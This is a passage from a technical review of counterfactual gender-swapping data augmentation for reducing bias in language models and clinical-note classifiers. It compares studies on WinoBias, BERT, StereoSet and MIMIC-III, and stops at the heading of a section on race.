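Zhao and colleagues tested three systems of different designs. On average, the systems' F1 scores were 21.1 points higher on the stereotyped sentences. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses correct links or makes wrong ones. The researchers traced part of this bias to OntoNotes, the standard training corpus for the task. In that corpus, over 80% of the people mentioned with a gendered pronoun are male, and phrases for men are more than twice as likely as phrases for women to include a job title.

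To balance the corpus, the researchers first replaced names with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama ... Obama" became "E1 E2 ... E2". They then hired crowd workers to rewrite gendered phrases from one part of OntoNotes. Five workers marked each phrase as male, female or neither, and rewrote the gendered ones for the other gender. The researchers compared the original and rewritten phrases to get swap rules such as "she" to "he" and "Mr." to "Mrs." Where workers chose different replacements, the researchers used the most frequent one, except that a part-of-speech tagger chose between "him" and "his" as the replacement for "her". After both steps, "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to her house".

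The final version of the neural system, the most modern of the three, trained on the original and swapped text together. It also used debiased word vectors, which are word embeddings from which an older method had removed gender. These are its F1 scores on the test set:

| Sentences | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, before | 74.9 | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| Type 1, after | 62.4 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
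| Type 2, before | 88.6 | 77.3 | 11.3 |
| Type 2, after | 78.4 | 78.0 | 0.4 |

On ordinary OntoNotes text, the score fell only slightly, from 67.2 to 66.5. The type 1 gap closed because the system gained about as much on the counter-stereotyped sentences as it lost on the stereotyped ones. On type 2, it gained less than one point on the counter-stereotyped sentences and lost ten on the stereotyped ones, so the gap closed almost entirely because its score on the latter fell.

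Swapping probably wasn't to blame for that loss. Zhao and colleagues also trained the neural system with some of the changes left out, and scored these versions on a separate development set:

| Changes made | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | Type 2 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 13.5 | 82.0 |
| Placeholders for names | 21.3 | 16.1 | 78.3 |
| Placeholders and debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 | 81.9 |
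| Placeholders and swapping | 5.9 | 2.8 | 85.1 |
| All three | 1.1 | 2.1 | 82.4 |

Once the placeholders were in place, swapping alone cut the type 1 gap by 15.4 points and the debiased vectors alone cut it by 13.4, so either one removed most of the remaining gap. Swapping without the debiased vectors also raised the average type 2 score above that of the untreated system, but adding the vectors lowered it again.

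Swapping reduced bias much less in an older system built on hand-designed features. With placeholders in place, it reduced the system's type 1 gap only from 9.1 to 7.7. The system looks up gender in an outside list of how often each noun phrase occurs in male and female contexts, and swapping the training text doesn't change that list. When Zhao and colleagues balanced the list instead, the gap fell to 0.2.

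WinoBias measures bias where a system has few clues besides gender. To see how much gender matters in ordinary text, the team ran the neural system on a gender-swapped copy of the OntoNotes development set. The system had been trained with placeholders but without swapping, and its score fell only from 66.4 on the original set to 65.9 on the swapped copy. The team also warns that a system can pass WinoBias and still be biased.

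### Pretrained models

From 2018 onwards, developers increasingly built language systems by pretraining a general model on a large body of text and then fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a particular task. Swapping the pretraining text could in principle reduce bias in every system built on the model. Webster, Wang and colleagues tried this in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) with BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, and its relative ALBERT. They pretrained both from scratch on Wikipedia with CDA, using a published list of gendered word pairs.

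The researchers measured bias in four ways. A coreference test measured how closely a system's tendency to link "she" to an occupation followed the real share of women in it. A similarity test compared "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" with "A nurse is walking", and checked whether the difference in scores also followed the share of women in the occupation. In the third test, a classifier predicted people's professions from real web biographies. The researchers compared its true positive rates for women and men, and measured how steeply the gap rose with the share of women in the profession. Finally, they had the models complete sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college" and counted the completions per sentence that were clearly more likely for one gender. On every measure, zero means no detectable bias.

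| Test | BERT | BERT with CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT with CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Real biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Completions after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Completions after first names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

The drops in bias on coreference and similarity are large, while performance on the tasks themselves fell by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the biographies test uses text that people wrote for other purposes, and CDA did not help there. Webster and colleagues caution that this dataset contains wrong labels.

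They also tried increasing dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and needs no word list. In BERT, it reduced the coreference bias further than CDA did, to 0.10, but performance on the task fell from 0.93 to 0.88.

Training on the swapped sentences without the originals changed the scores more than ordinary CDA did, but sometimes made the model link occupations to the opposite gender from the stereotype. Fine-tuning on the similarity task brought back some of the bias that CDA had removed, but the model remained less biased than an untreated one.

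#### Chance differences between training runs

Comparing one treated model with one untreated model can mislead, because two training runs on the same text can produce models with very different biases. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the standard-sized BERT 25 times, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. On the coreference test, the models' correlation with real occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The drop from 0.37 to 0.25 that Webster and colleagues found in their larger BERT is small by comparison and might be due to chance.

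Sellam and colleagues then gave each of the 25 models a short extra round of training on swapped text and compared it with its earlier version. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.001). Accuracy barely changed, from 62.6% to 62.3%. This is the best-controlled evidence that swapping reduces bias on a task, although it covers only one task and one small model.

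Another 25 models, trained on swapped text from the beginning, had an average correlation of 0.192, but this further improvement was not statistically significant. The extra round took 50,000 training steps, compared with two million for a full run, so it may provide most of the benefit with about a fortieth of the training.

### Comparisons with other methods

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, found a much less consistent effect. They compared CDA with four other methods on BERT, two of its relatives, and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. For CDA and dropout, they trained the models further on Wikipedia. INLP and SentenceDebias change the model's internal representations by removing the directions that carry gender. Self-Debias leaves the model unchanged, but prompts it to produce discriminatory text and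 then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely.

For gender, the results on StereoSet, where 50% is ideal, were as follows. Lower perplexity means that the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Method | BERT, stereotype score | GPT-2, stereotype score | GPT-2, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 62.7% | 30.2 |
| CDA | 59.6% | 64.0% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 60.7% | 63.4% | 37.4 |
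| INLP | 57.3% | 60.2% | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4% | 56.1% | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3% | 60.8% | 31.9 |

CDA slightly reduced BERT's bias and slightly increased GPT-2's. For race and religion, it sometimes appeared to do better. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence expresses a stereotype, CDA lowered GPT-2's religion score from 62.9% to 51.4%. But only 105 of the pairs concern religion, so the improvement comes from 12 pairs. Self-Debias was the only method that lowered the StereoSet scores of both BERT and GPT-2 for gender, race and religion.

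A model that is bad at language can also appear unbiased. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%. StereoSet therefore includes a meaningless option in each example, such as "our housekeeper is computer", and measures how often a model prefers a meaningful one. CDA reduced this language-modelling score from 84.2% to 83.1% in BERT and from 91.0% to 90.4% in GPT-2. The 17% rise in GPT-2's perplexity is a clearer sign of damage. But after fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks, BERT scored about the same with CDA as without it, and GPT-2 scored slightly higher with it.

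The swaps may not have caused the damage. GPT-2 changed in nearly the same way with dropout, which used no swapped text. On a test of associations in the model's representations, where zero means no bias, its average score for gender rose from 0.113 to 0.480 with CDA and 0.476 with dropout. For religion, the score fell from 0.376 to 0.138 with CDA and 0.134 with dropout. Both treatments included extra training on Wikipedia, which is therefore a likely cause of much of the change, good and bad. The comparison can't confirm this because it did not include a model given the same extra training without swaps or added dropout.

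### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain the loss of language ability differently. They argue that swapped sentences are too simple and too unlike the text the model first learned from, so training on them pulls the model away from natural language. Their method, Context-CDA, uses a larger model to rewrite the swapped sentences.

The method starts with an ordinary word-list swap, applied to news commentary. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) then rephrases each swapped sentence and adds context. To filter out sentences likely to confuse the smaller model being debiased, the method samples several rephrasings of each sentence and groups those with the same meaning. If the probability is spread over many meanings, the sentence has high "semantic entropy". The method discards the 30% of sentences with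 the highest entropy and trains the smaller model on the rest.

| Model and treatment | Stereotype score | Language-modelling score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, untreated | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
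| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

The combined score multiplies the language-modelling score $L$ by a penalty for any stereotype score $S$ that differs from 50:

$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

Plain CDA gave BERT a worse combined score than no treatment, because the loss of language ability outweighed the small drop in bias. Context-CDA avoided most of that loss and reduced the stereotype score a little further. Parihar and colleagues report a similar pattern for DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3.2 1B.

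Context-CDA's advantage over plain CDA may be smaller than it appears from these figures. Plain CDA lowered BERT's language-modelling score by 11.5 points here, but by only 1.1 points in the experiments by Meade and colleagues. Parihar and colleagues used different text and trained for many more passes over it, with bias scores settling only after 75 to 85 passes. That long training on a narrow corpus could have caused some of the damage that Context-CDA repairs. Parihar and colleagues also chose the 30% threshold using the same benchmarks they used to judge the method. Their table swaps the GPT-2 scores that Meade and colleagues reported for two rival methods, Self-Debias and SentenceDebias, so it can't be used to compare Context-CDA with either.

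On three practical tasks, the added context made little difference. BERT showed less bias with Context-CDA than with plain CDA on sentence similarity, and about the same on the other two, including the biographies. GPT-2 showed about the same bias with either method on all three. The models tested are also small. Llama 3.2 1B has about one billion parameters and the standard BERT about 110 million, so the results don't show how the method would work on the much larger models people now use.

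### Testing with the words used in training

Many of these tests, including WinoBias, measure bias by making the same edit that CDA makes in training. The test sentences are new, so a smaller gap shows that the model applies what it learned to unfamiliar contexts, but only for words on the swap list. A model can treat those words as interchangeable and still react to other signs of gender.

Webster and colleagues noticed in their own results that the tests on which CDA did best all used the same list of gendered words as the swaps. First names were not on that list, and CDA barely changed BERT's completions after them.

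They then tested directly how far the effect spreads by replacing only names beginning with A to M and measuring the bias for those names and for names beginning with N to Z. The best version chose the gender of each new name at random. It cut the number of gendered completions from 3.9 to 1.2 (about 70%) for A to M names and from 2.5 to 2.0 (20%) for N to Z names. So the model did learn something about gender in general, but the benefit was much smaller for names that were not swapped in training.

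Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, made the test text more natural by taking passages from fiction. Each of the 1,002 passages comes in four versions. One is the original, one exchanges the names of characters of the same gender, and two swap the characters' genders. The same-gender version matters because a model may change its answer when any name changes. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the inconsistency within a gender from the inconsistency across genders:

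$$\Delta I = I_{\text{across}} - I_{\text{within}}$$

This measure detected bias that a comparison of averages did not show. The larger BERT was right on 72.6% of the male versions and 72.1% of the female ones, not a significant difference. But it gave inconsistent answers significantly more often across genders than within them. It did better with men in some passages and with women in others, so the differences cancelled out in the averages.

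Xie and colleagues also found that CDA reduced this bias more when it swapped names than when it replaced them with placeholders, which supports Hall Maudslay and colleagues' argument for paired names. But the test has some of the same circularity, because it also swaps names, and its list of gendered words extends one from Zhao and colleagues. Training a model on swapped names is therefore very close to training it on the test.

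### Bias without gender words

Indirect bias can survive even when a word like "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for two methods that remove gender from word embeddings. Both had removed most of the bias by the usual measure, but in a clustering test the formerly biased words still separated into their old male and female groups, with 92.5% accuracy for one method and 85.6% for the other. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Hall Maudslay and colleagues later used the same clustering test on swapped text.

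Gonen and Goldberg argue that this indirect bias is the more dangerous kind. A system that screens résumés can favour men without using a gender word, by learning from some stereotyped words and generalising to others.

They did not test swapping, but it can leave the same associations in place. Suppose 30 of 100 sentences about nurses contain the word "caring", but only 10 of 100 about doctors do. Swapping changes the pronouns but not the word "caring", so after CDA the counts are 60 of 200 and 20 of 200, the same proportions as before. However, Hall Maudslay and colleagues roughly halved the clustering by swapping with paired names, so that method does more than balance the pronouns.

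Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, tested whether hidden associations affect a real task. The test sentences contain no gender words, as in "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful." Here "they" refers to the nurse, and the sentence is stereotyped because people associate both nursing and the word "beautiful" with women. Exchanging "doctor" and "nurse" gives the counter-stereotyped version. The difference in performance between the two kinds of sentence measures the hidden bias.

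| Word embeddings | Training text | Gap on WinoBias | Gap without gender words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| Standard | With swapped copy | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Debiased after training | Original | 7.4 | 14.3 |
| Debiased after training | With swapped copy | 2.1 | 27.0 |
| Debiased during training | Original | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Debiased during training | With swapped copy | 7.0 | 2.4 |

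Swapping alone removed almost two-thirds of the hidden bias, while changing only the embeddings barely reduced it. Gonen and Goldberg's criticism therefore applies less strongly to swapping than to the methods they examined.

The combination that Zhao and colleagues used, swapped text with embeddings debiased after training, did best on WinoBias and worst on the hidden test, so a developer who looked only at WinoBias would have picked the system with the largest hidden bias. On the hidden test, its score rose from 63.6% to 77.1% on the stereotyped sentences and hardly at all on the others. With embeddings debiased during training, swapping nearly eliminated the gap on the hidden test, but on WinoBias the system became better at the counter-stereotyped sentences than at the stereotyped ones. Dawkins found no measure of the embeddings that could explain which combinations would work.

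### What a model learns from edited text

Hidden bias matters most when the text contains proxies, which are words that are not on the swap list but still reveal the attribute. Swapping can make a model rely more on these proxies.

Suppose a classifier learns to tell nurses from surgeons from the biographies of 100 women and 100 men. In this training set, 75 of the women and 25 of the men are nurses. "Ballet" appears as a hobby in 90 of the women's biographies and 10 of the men's, but among people of the same gender, those who list it are no more or less likely to be nurses. If the classifier can use only gender words and hobbies, it will therefore rely on "she" and give every woman a 75% chance of being a nurse and every man a 25% chance, whether or not they list ballet.

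After CDA, "she" appears equally often with both jobs, so it doesn't help the classifier predict which job someone has, but "ballet" now does. About 70 of the 100 people who mention ballet are nurses, compared with 30 of the 100 who don't. The classifier will therefore give the women an average 66% chance of being nurses, and the men 34%.

| | Average for women | Average for men | Gap | Flip rate on gender words |
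|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CDA | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 100% |
| After CDA | 66% | 34% | 32 points | 0% |

The classifier is now perfectly invariant, but 64% of the gap between real women and men remains. In this example, the remaining share is the square of the difference between 90% and 10%, or $0.8^2$. A weaker proxy would preserve less of the gap, but real biographies contain many proxies. This could be why Webster and colleagues saw no improvement on biographies, where women's and men's texts differ in far more than pronouns.

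Research on a related kind of training data also suggests that models learn mainly about the words that change. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied edits that deliberately change the correct answer. If two children are eating pizza, "The two children are eating something" is true, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes it false. A model trained on such pairs can learn to check only the verb, and so miss the error when an edit changes "two" to "three".

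They sorted the edits by type and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that type, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary data. It scored lower than the ordinary-data model on examples with replaced words (67.8% against 75.2%) and on examples with negation (55.0% against 69.3%).

Joshi and He explain the loss with a simple linear model. Some features of a text really determine the answer, and others only happen to go with it. If the edits change every feature that matters, the model learns to ignore the accidental ones. If the edits change only some, the features that matter but stay fixed look accidental too. Let $s$ be the share of the useful signal that the edited features carry, on a scale where the whole is 1. Under their assumptions, the edited data makes the model worse than no edits at all whenever

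$$s < \frac{1 + \sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

Attribute swaps keep the answer the same, so this threshold doesn't carry over to CDA. In both cases, though, a model learns how to treat the features that the edits change and learns little or nothing useful about the rest. Joshi and He found that mixing more types of edit helped with unfamiliar text. The equivalent for CDA would be to swap names, hobbies and other proxies along with the pronouns, but each additional swap makes it less certain that the original label still fits.

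Edited data may also help simply because it adds training examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared training on examples edited to change the correct answer with training on a similar amount of ordinary data for the same task, and found no advantage for the edited examples.

### Word associations and behaviour on tasks

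Meade and colleagues' bias scores are intrinsic measures, as are most of those for Context-CDA. The evidence on how these measures relate to bias on tasks has become more detailed since 2020, but it gives little more reason to rely on them.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested hundreds of models whose embeddings the researchers had deliberately made more or less biased. For coreference, bias on the task correlated moderately with measured embedding bias for one type of embedding and not at all for another. For detecting hate speech in English and Spanish, the two had no consistent relationship, and in some conditions the models' results became fairer as their embeddings became more biased.

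Later work suggests that a mismatch between the tests caused part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both measures. The link with WinoBias became moderate to strong, but hate speech detection still showed little or none. Even embeddings with an intrinsic score of exactly zero left a gap of about 10 F1 points on WinoBias. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias on a task showed almost no correlation ($r^2 = 0.025$) when computed on a different dataset.

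*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that intrinsic tests can disagree with one another, and that a model's score can change while its behaviour stays the same. Recent studies still judge swapping by such scores. For example, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) applied CDA to BERT and three related models, and measured bias through the probabilities the models give to hidden words.

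The results for ALBERT show that an intrinsic score can be badly misleading about the effect of swapping. With CDA, the number of gendered completions after first names rose from 3.1 to 3.7, which would suggest that the treatment had failed, but bias on the coreference task fell by about three-quarters, from 0.50 to 0.12.

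## What happened when swapping was tried on clinical notes?

Few researchers have trained a model on gender-swapped patient notes. The most thorough attempt is Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah's *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on patient phenotyping* (2023). They trained models to recognise four psychiatric conditions, then counted how often a model changed its answer when only the gender words in a note changed.

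### The notes and the four training sets

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of patients treated in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Physicians and clinical researchers had labelled several hundred of the notes with the patient's conditions. Sogancioglu and colleagues used the labels for depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse, and psychiatric disorders other than depression, such as schizophrenia and anxiety. The labels are fairly broad. For example, a note that mentions an antidepressant prescription or describes a suicide attempt gets the depression label even without a diagnosis.

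The team represented each note as the average of the embeddings, or word vectors, of all its words. They compared vectors from four sources: Google News, medical research papers (BioWordVec), Wikipedia and books (the standard BERT), and MIMIC-III itself (Clinical-BERT). A support vector machine, a standard program that learns a boundary between two classes, then predicted from the averaged vector whether the patient had the condition.

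The swap used a very short list:

| Male | Female | Neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|
| he | she | patient |
| man | woman | patient |
| his | her | its |
| him | her | its |
| male | female | (blank) |
| Sex: M | Sex: F | Sex: (blank) |

For each condition and each kind of vector, the team trained one model on the original notes, one on the swapped notes alone, one on neutralised notes, and one on the originals plus their swapped copies (CDA). They tested every model on the same matched pairs, made by swapping the gender words in new notes.

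### What the extra copies changed

The untreated models were often inconsistent, and CDA almost eliminated the problem. Across all 16 combinations of condition and vectors, the average flip rate fell from about 4.6% to 0.4%, and no model trained with CDA exceeded 2%. These are six of the 16:

| Condition and word vectors | Flip rate, original notes | Flip rate, neutralised | Flip rate, CDA | F1, original notes | F1, CDA |
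|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol abuse, general BERT | 14% | 3% | 1% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Alcohol abuse, BioWordVec | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Substance abuse, general BERT | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Depression, general BERT | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Depression, news | 4% | 25% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Other psychiatric disorders, news | 2% | 4% | 0% | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The worst case was alcohol abuse with general BERT vectors, where the untreated model gave different answers for 30 of 210 pairs. When the patient did not have the condition, it wrongly flagged the female version of a note 38% as often as the male version. With CDA, this rose to 95%.

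The training notes explain most of this bias. They included 100 men, 50 with alcohol abuse, and 60 women, 10 with it. A model could therefore learn that "he" meant a 50% chance of alcohol abuse and "she" a 17% chance. After CDA, male and female words each appear in 60 notes with alcohol abuse and 100 without it, so the rate is 37.5% for both.

F1 rose in nine of the 16 combinations and fell in seven, with an average gain of about two points. For alcohol abuse, it fell with three of the four kinds of vectors. The average also depends heavily on two large gains with news vectors, including the jump from 0.57 to 0.74 for other psychiatric disorders. The other three training sets all gave 0.57 there, so the gain may have come from having twice as many examples, or from the settings the team tuned on them, rather than from the gender balance. With about 200 test notes per condition and no error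 margins, a change of two or three points could easily be chance.

### Why neutral training notes made some models worse

For depression, neutralising the training notes raised the flip rate with all four kinds of vectors, although one would expect a model trained without gender words to ignore them. With news vectors, the rate rose from 4% to 25%, or about 53 of 211 pairs, and the model was more likely to predict "depressed" when the note said "she".

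Sogancioglu and colleagues attribute this to bias already in the vectors. In the news vectors, words for depression lie closer to female words than to male ones, so a "she" in a test note moves the average towards depression even if the model never saw that word in training.

The results from models trained only on swapped notes support this explanation. If the bias came only from the training notes, exchanging every gender word in them should reverse it. It did for alcohol abuse, with all four kinds of vectors. For depression, the bias did not reverse with the news vectors, where it still favoured women, or with BioWordVec, where it still favoured men.

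A simple case shows how removing the pronouns can make things worse. Suppose a note has $n$ words and the swap changes $k$ of them from "he" to "she". If the classifier is linear, with weights $\theta$, its score changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{k}{n}\,\theta \cdot (w_{\text{she}} - w_{\text{he}})$$

where $w$ is a word's vector. The depression training set was balanced, with 90 women and 90 men in each class. Pronouns in the original notes therefore varied without helping to predict the answer, which gave training a reason to keep $\theta \cdot (w_{\text{she}} - w_{\text{he}})$ small. Neutralised notes gave it no such reason. The classifier could put weight on anything that separated the vectors of depressed patients from the others, including a direction that also separates "she" from "he".

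For alcohol abuse, where the training notes were the main source of bias, neutralising them cut the flip rates from 7–14% to 1–3%.

But the 25% figure is weak evidence of how well neutralisation works as a remedy. To expose the bias in the vectors, the team neutralised only the training notes and left the gender words in the test notes. A hospital using this method would presumably neutralise incoming notes too. The two notes in each pair would then be identical, so the flip rate would necessarily be zero.

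The harm also depends on the classifier. An earlier version of the study, *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, compared how often models missed depression in the two versions of each note, expressed as a ratio where 1 means equally often. With news vectors, neutralised training lowered the ratio from 0.90 to 0.36 for a support vector machine and from 0.61 to 0.37 for a small neural network, but only from 0.91 to 0.88 for a random forest. CDA kept the ratio at 0.90 or above for all three classifiers and all four kinds of vectors, though in a few cases it was slightly lower than without treatment.

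Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, yet both kinds of clinical vectors associated it with men, so the bias in the vectors doesn't simply reflect who gets ill. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues had already reported the same mismatch in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (2022). The 2023 team suspect that symptoms and male pronouns happen to occur together more often in the clinical text. They also found that the amount of bias measured in the vectors did not predict how unfair the resulting model would be.

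### How much the test covers

The study provides good evidence that CDA makes a classifier ignore the listed words, but much less evidence about how the classifier treats women and men.

One reason is that the test pairs use the same word list as the training copies, a circularity that also affects many tests outside medicine. The list has no names, titles or family words, so the test can't show whether the model still reacts to "Mrs" or "husband".

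The test set also includes only three women with alcohol abuse and two with substance abuse. The fairness ratios don't reflect this, because they compare two versions of the same notes. All 47 test notes with alcohol abuse appear once with female words, but 44 of them describe men. If women's drinking is recorded differently, perhaps because doctors ask about it less or describe it in other terms, this test would not show whether the model misses it.

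The flip rate also doesn't measure how far a model's confidence moves. For one note, Sogancioglu and colleagues found that the untreated model gave a 51% chance of depression with female words and 48% with male ones. That small shift counts as a flip because it crosses the 50% threshold, while a shift from 60% to 90% would not.

The choice of conditions also made swapping relatively safe. Both sexes suffer from depression and addiction, so the old label usually remains plausible after a swap. The list has no anatomical terms, and none of the four conditions depends on anatomy. The results therefore don't show how swapping handles sex-linked content, such as a note about a pregnancy, where a swap can make the text false. The team warns against applying the method to text that patients write themselves, such as social media posts, because gender can show throughout a person's writing and not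 only in the pronouns.

### Deleting the words that distinguish men's notes from women's

By contrast, Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, used a program to find the words that best distinguish men's notes from women's, and then deleted those words.

Their measure, rank-turbulence divergence, compares how common a word is in the two sets of notes. Let $r_F$ be the word's rank by frequency in women's notes, where 1 is the most common word, and $r_M$ its rank in men's notes. The word's contribution is proportional to

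$$\left|\frac{1}{r_F^{\alpha}} - \frac{1}{r_M^{\alpha}}\right|^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how much rare words count, and Minot and colleagues set it to 1/3. In MIMIC-III, "husband" ranks 495th in women's notes and 5,114th in men's, which gives a score of about 0.134. "Sister" is about equally common in both, ranking roughly 1,214th and 1,365th, and scores about 0.015. Although both words are gendered, "husband" counts nine times as much as "sister" because the measure depends on how doctors use a word rather than on its meaning.

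Pronouns contribute most. A supplementary ranking that evidently leaves them out has "wife" first, "husband" fourth, "prostate" fifth and "breast" sixth. "Hysterectomy" and "scrotum" also rank high, as do Flomax, a drug for urinary problems that doctors mostly prescribe to men, and hypothyroidism, which is more common in women.

The program ranks the words by how much they contribute to the total divergence, then deletes them from the highest down until it has removed a chosen share of it. To see what information the deletions had removed, Minot and colleagues trained Clinical-BERT on the shortened notes to identify either the patient's gender or one of ten common conditions. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

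| Share of divergence deleted | Score for gender | Scores for medical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.9 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| 10% (268 words) | About 0.2 | Almost unchanged for most conditions |
| 50% | Little further change | Most of 123 conditions almost unaffected, with a simpler classifier |
| 70% | Little further change | Most of the ten lose 5% to 40% of their score; urinary tract infection loses all of it |
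| 80% | About 0 | Six of the ten show a clear loss only from about this point |

Deleting the first 268 words seems worthwhile because it hides most of the gender signal and barely affects diagnosis. Deleting more words shortens many notes drastically. The score fell most for urinary tract infection, which is also the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients, and Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomy may be the reason. However, that score was already the lowest before any words were deleted, so it had little room to fall.

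#### What remains after deletion

The low gender score after 10% deletion may be too optimistic. On a smaller collection of about 1,300 notes, Minot and colleagues deleted 20 obvious gender words by hand. After one pass through the training data, BERT's gender score fell from 0.94 to −0.06. After ten passes, still without those words, it was back up to 0.88, and Clinical-BERT's had recovered to 0.56. With more training, the models had found proxies for gender in the remaining text.

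This result casts doubt on a check in the study by Sogancioglu and colleagues. To confirm that their neutralised notes no longer revealed gender, they trained a gender classifier on them. It scored between 0.32 and 0.37, depending on the vectors, compared with more than 0.90 for a classifier trained on the original notes. They concluded that too little information remained for a model to infer gender, but guessing would have scored 0.50. A classifier that does much worse than guessing has learned something, even if what it learned led it to wrong answers on the test notes, which still had their pronouns. BERT's recovery to 0.88 suggests that notes without pronouns can still reveal a lot about gender.

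#### The three methods side by side

An invented note shows how the methods differ: "He is a male with prostate cancer. His wife is at the bedside."

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping with the short list | She is a female with prostate cancer. Her wife is at the bedside. |
| Neutralisation with the short list | patient is a with prostate cancer. its wife is at the bedside. |
| Deletion of the most gendered words | is a with cancer. is at the bedside. |

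Swapping keeps the note readable but makes it medically suspect. Neutralisation preserves the medical facts, although "prostate" and "wife" still suggest that the patient is a man. Deletion hides the patient's gender best and adds nothing false, but it removes the site of the cancer.

Deletion can also remove evidence about conditions that both sexes have. The fifteenth word in the supplementary ranking is "ciwa", a scale that nurses use to monitor alcohol withdrawal. It appears more often in men's notes, so the program treats it as gendered. For a model that detects alcohol abuse, it may be one of the most useful words in the note. CDA with the short list would keep the word and only add a copy of the note with the pronouns swapped.

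We can't tell from the published results which method is best, because Sogancioglu and colleagues measured flip rates, while Minot and colleagues measured how well a classifier could still identify gender. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. After CDA, for example, a note may reveal the patient's gender as clearly as before, while the classifier has learned to ignore the pronouns.

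### Later studies

Swapping has not become common practice for clinical notes. In *A survey of recent methods for addressing AI fairness and bias*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) screened 890 abstracts from biomedicine. Their example of CDA in clinical text is Minot and colleagues' deletion method. They say this method made the classification of health conditions fairer, which is a stronger claim than Minot and colleagues' own evidence supports.

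A later paper, *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025), considered swapping and rejected it. The researchers trained models to predict anxiety from the notes of a children's hospital in Cincinnati. They argued that swapping gender words might create unrealistic combinations of symptoms, but did not test this. Instead of swapping, they replaced names with labels such as "person1" and pronouns with "they".

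Their untreated models missed anxiety more often in girls than in boys, by nine percentage points on average. Neutralising names and pronouns widened this gap slightly. As in the earlier study, the test notes kept their gender words. Boys' and girls' notes also differed in ways that changing names and pronouns cannot fix. Boys' notes were about 540 words longer on average, and more often came from specialists such as neurologists.

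Removing the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive wording worked better, reducing the average gap by about a quarter. However, the gap fell from 13 points to 2 among five-year-olds but grew from 8 to 14 among ten-year-olds. The models were also weak, with an average accuracy of 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

Other researchers have used swapped medical text without training on patient notes. Rickman used swapped care records only to test finished models, and left out any that mentioned sex-specific body parts or domestic violence. In *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on teaching cases from a medical journal, varying the patient's gender and ethnicity. They excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health. The training reduced some biases but introduced new ones between ethnic groups.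 *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024) describes a similar approach in which a model adds a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to medical questions.

#### Race in clinical notes

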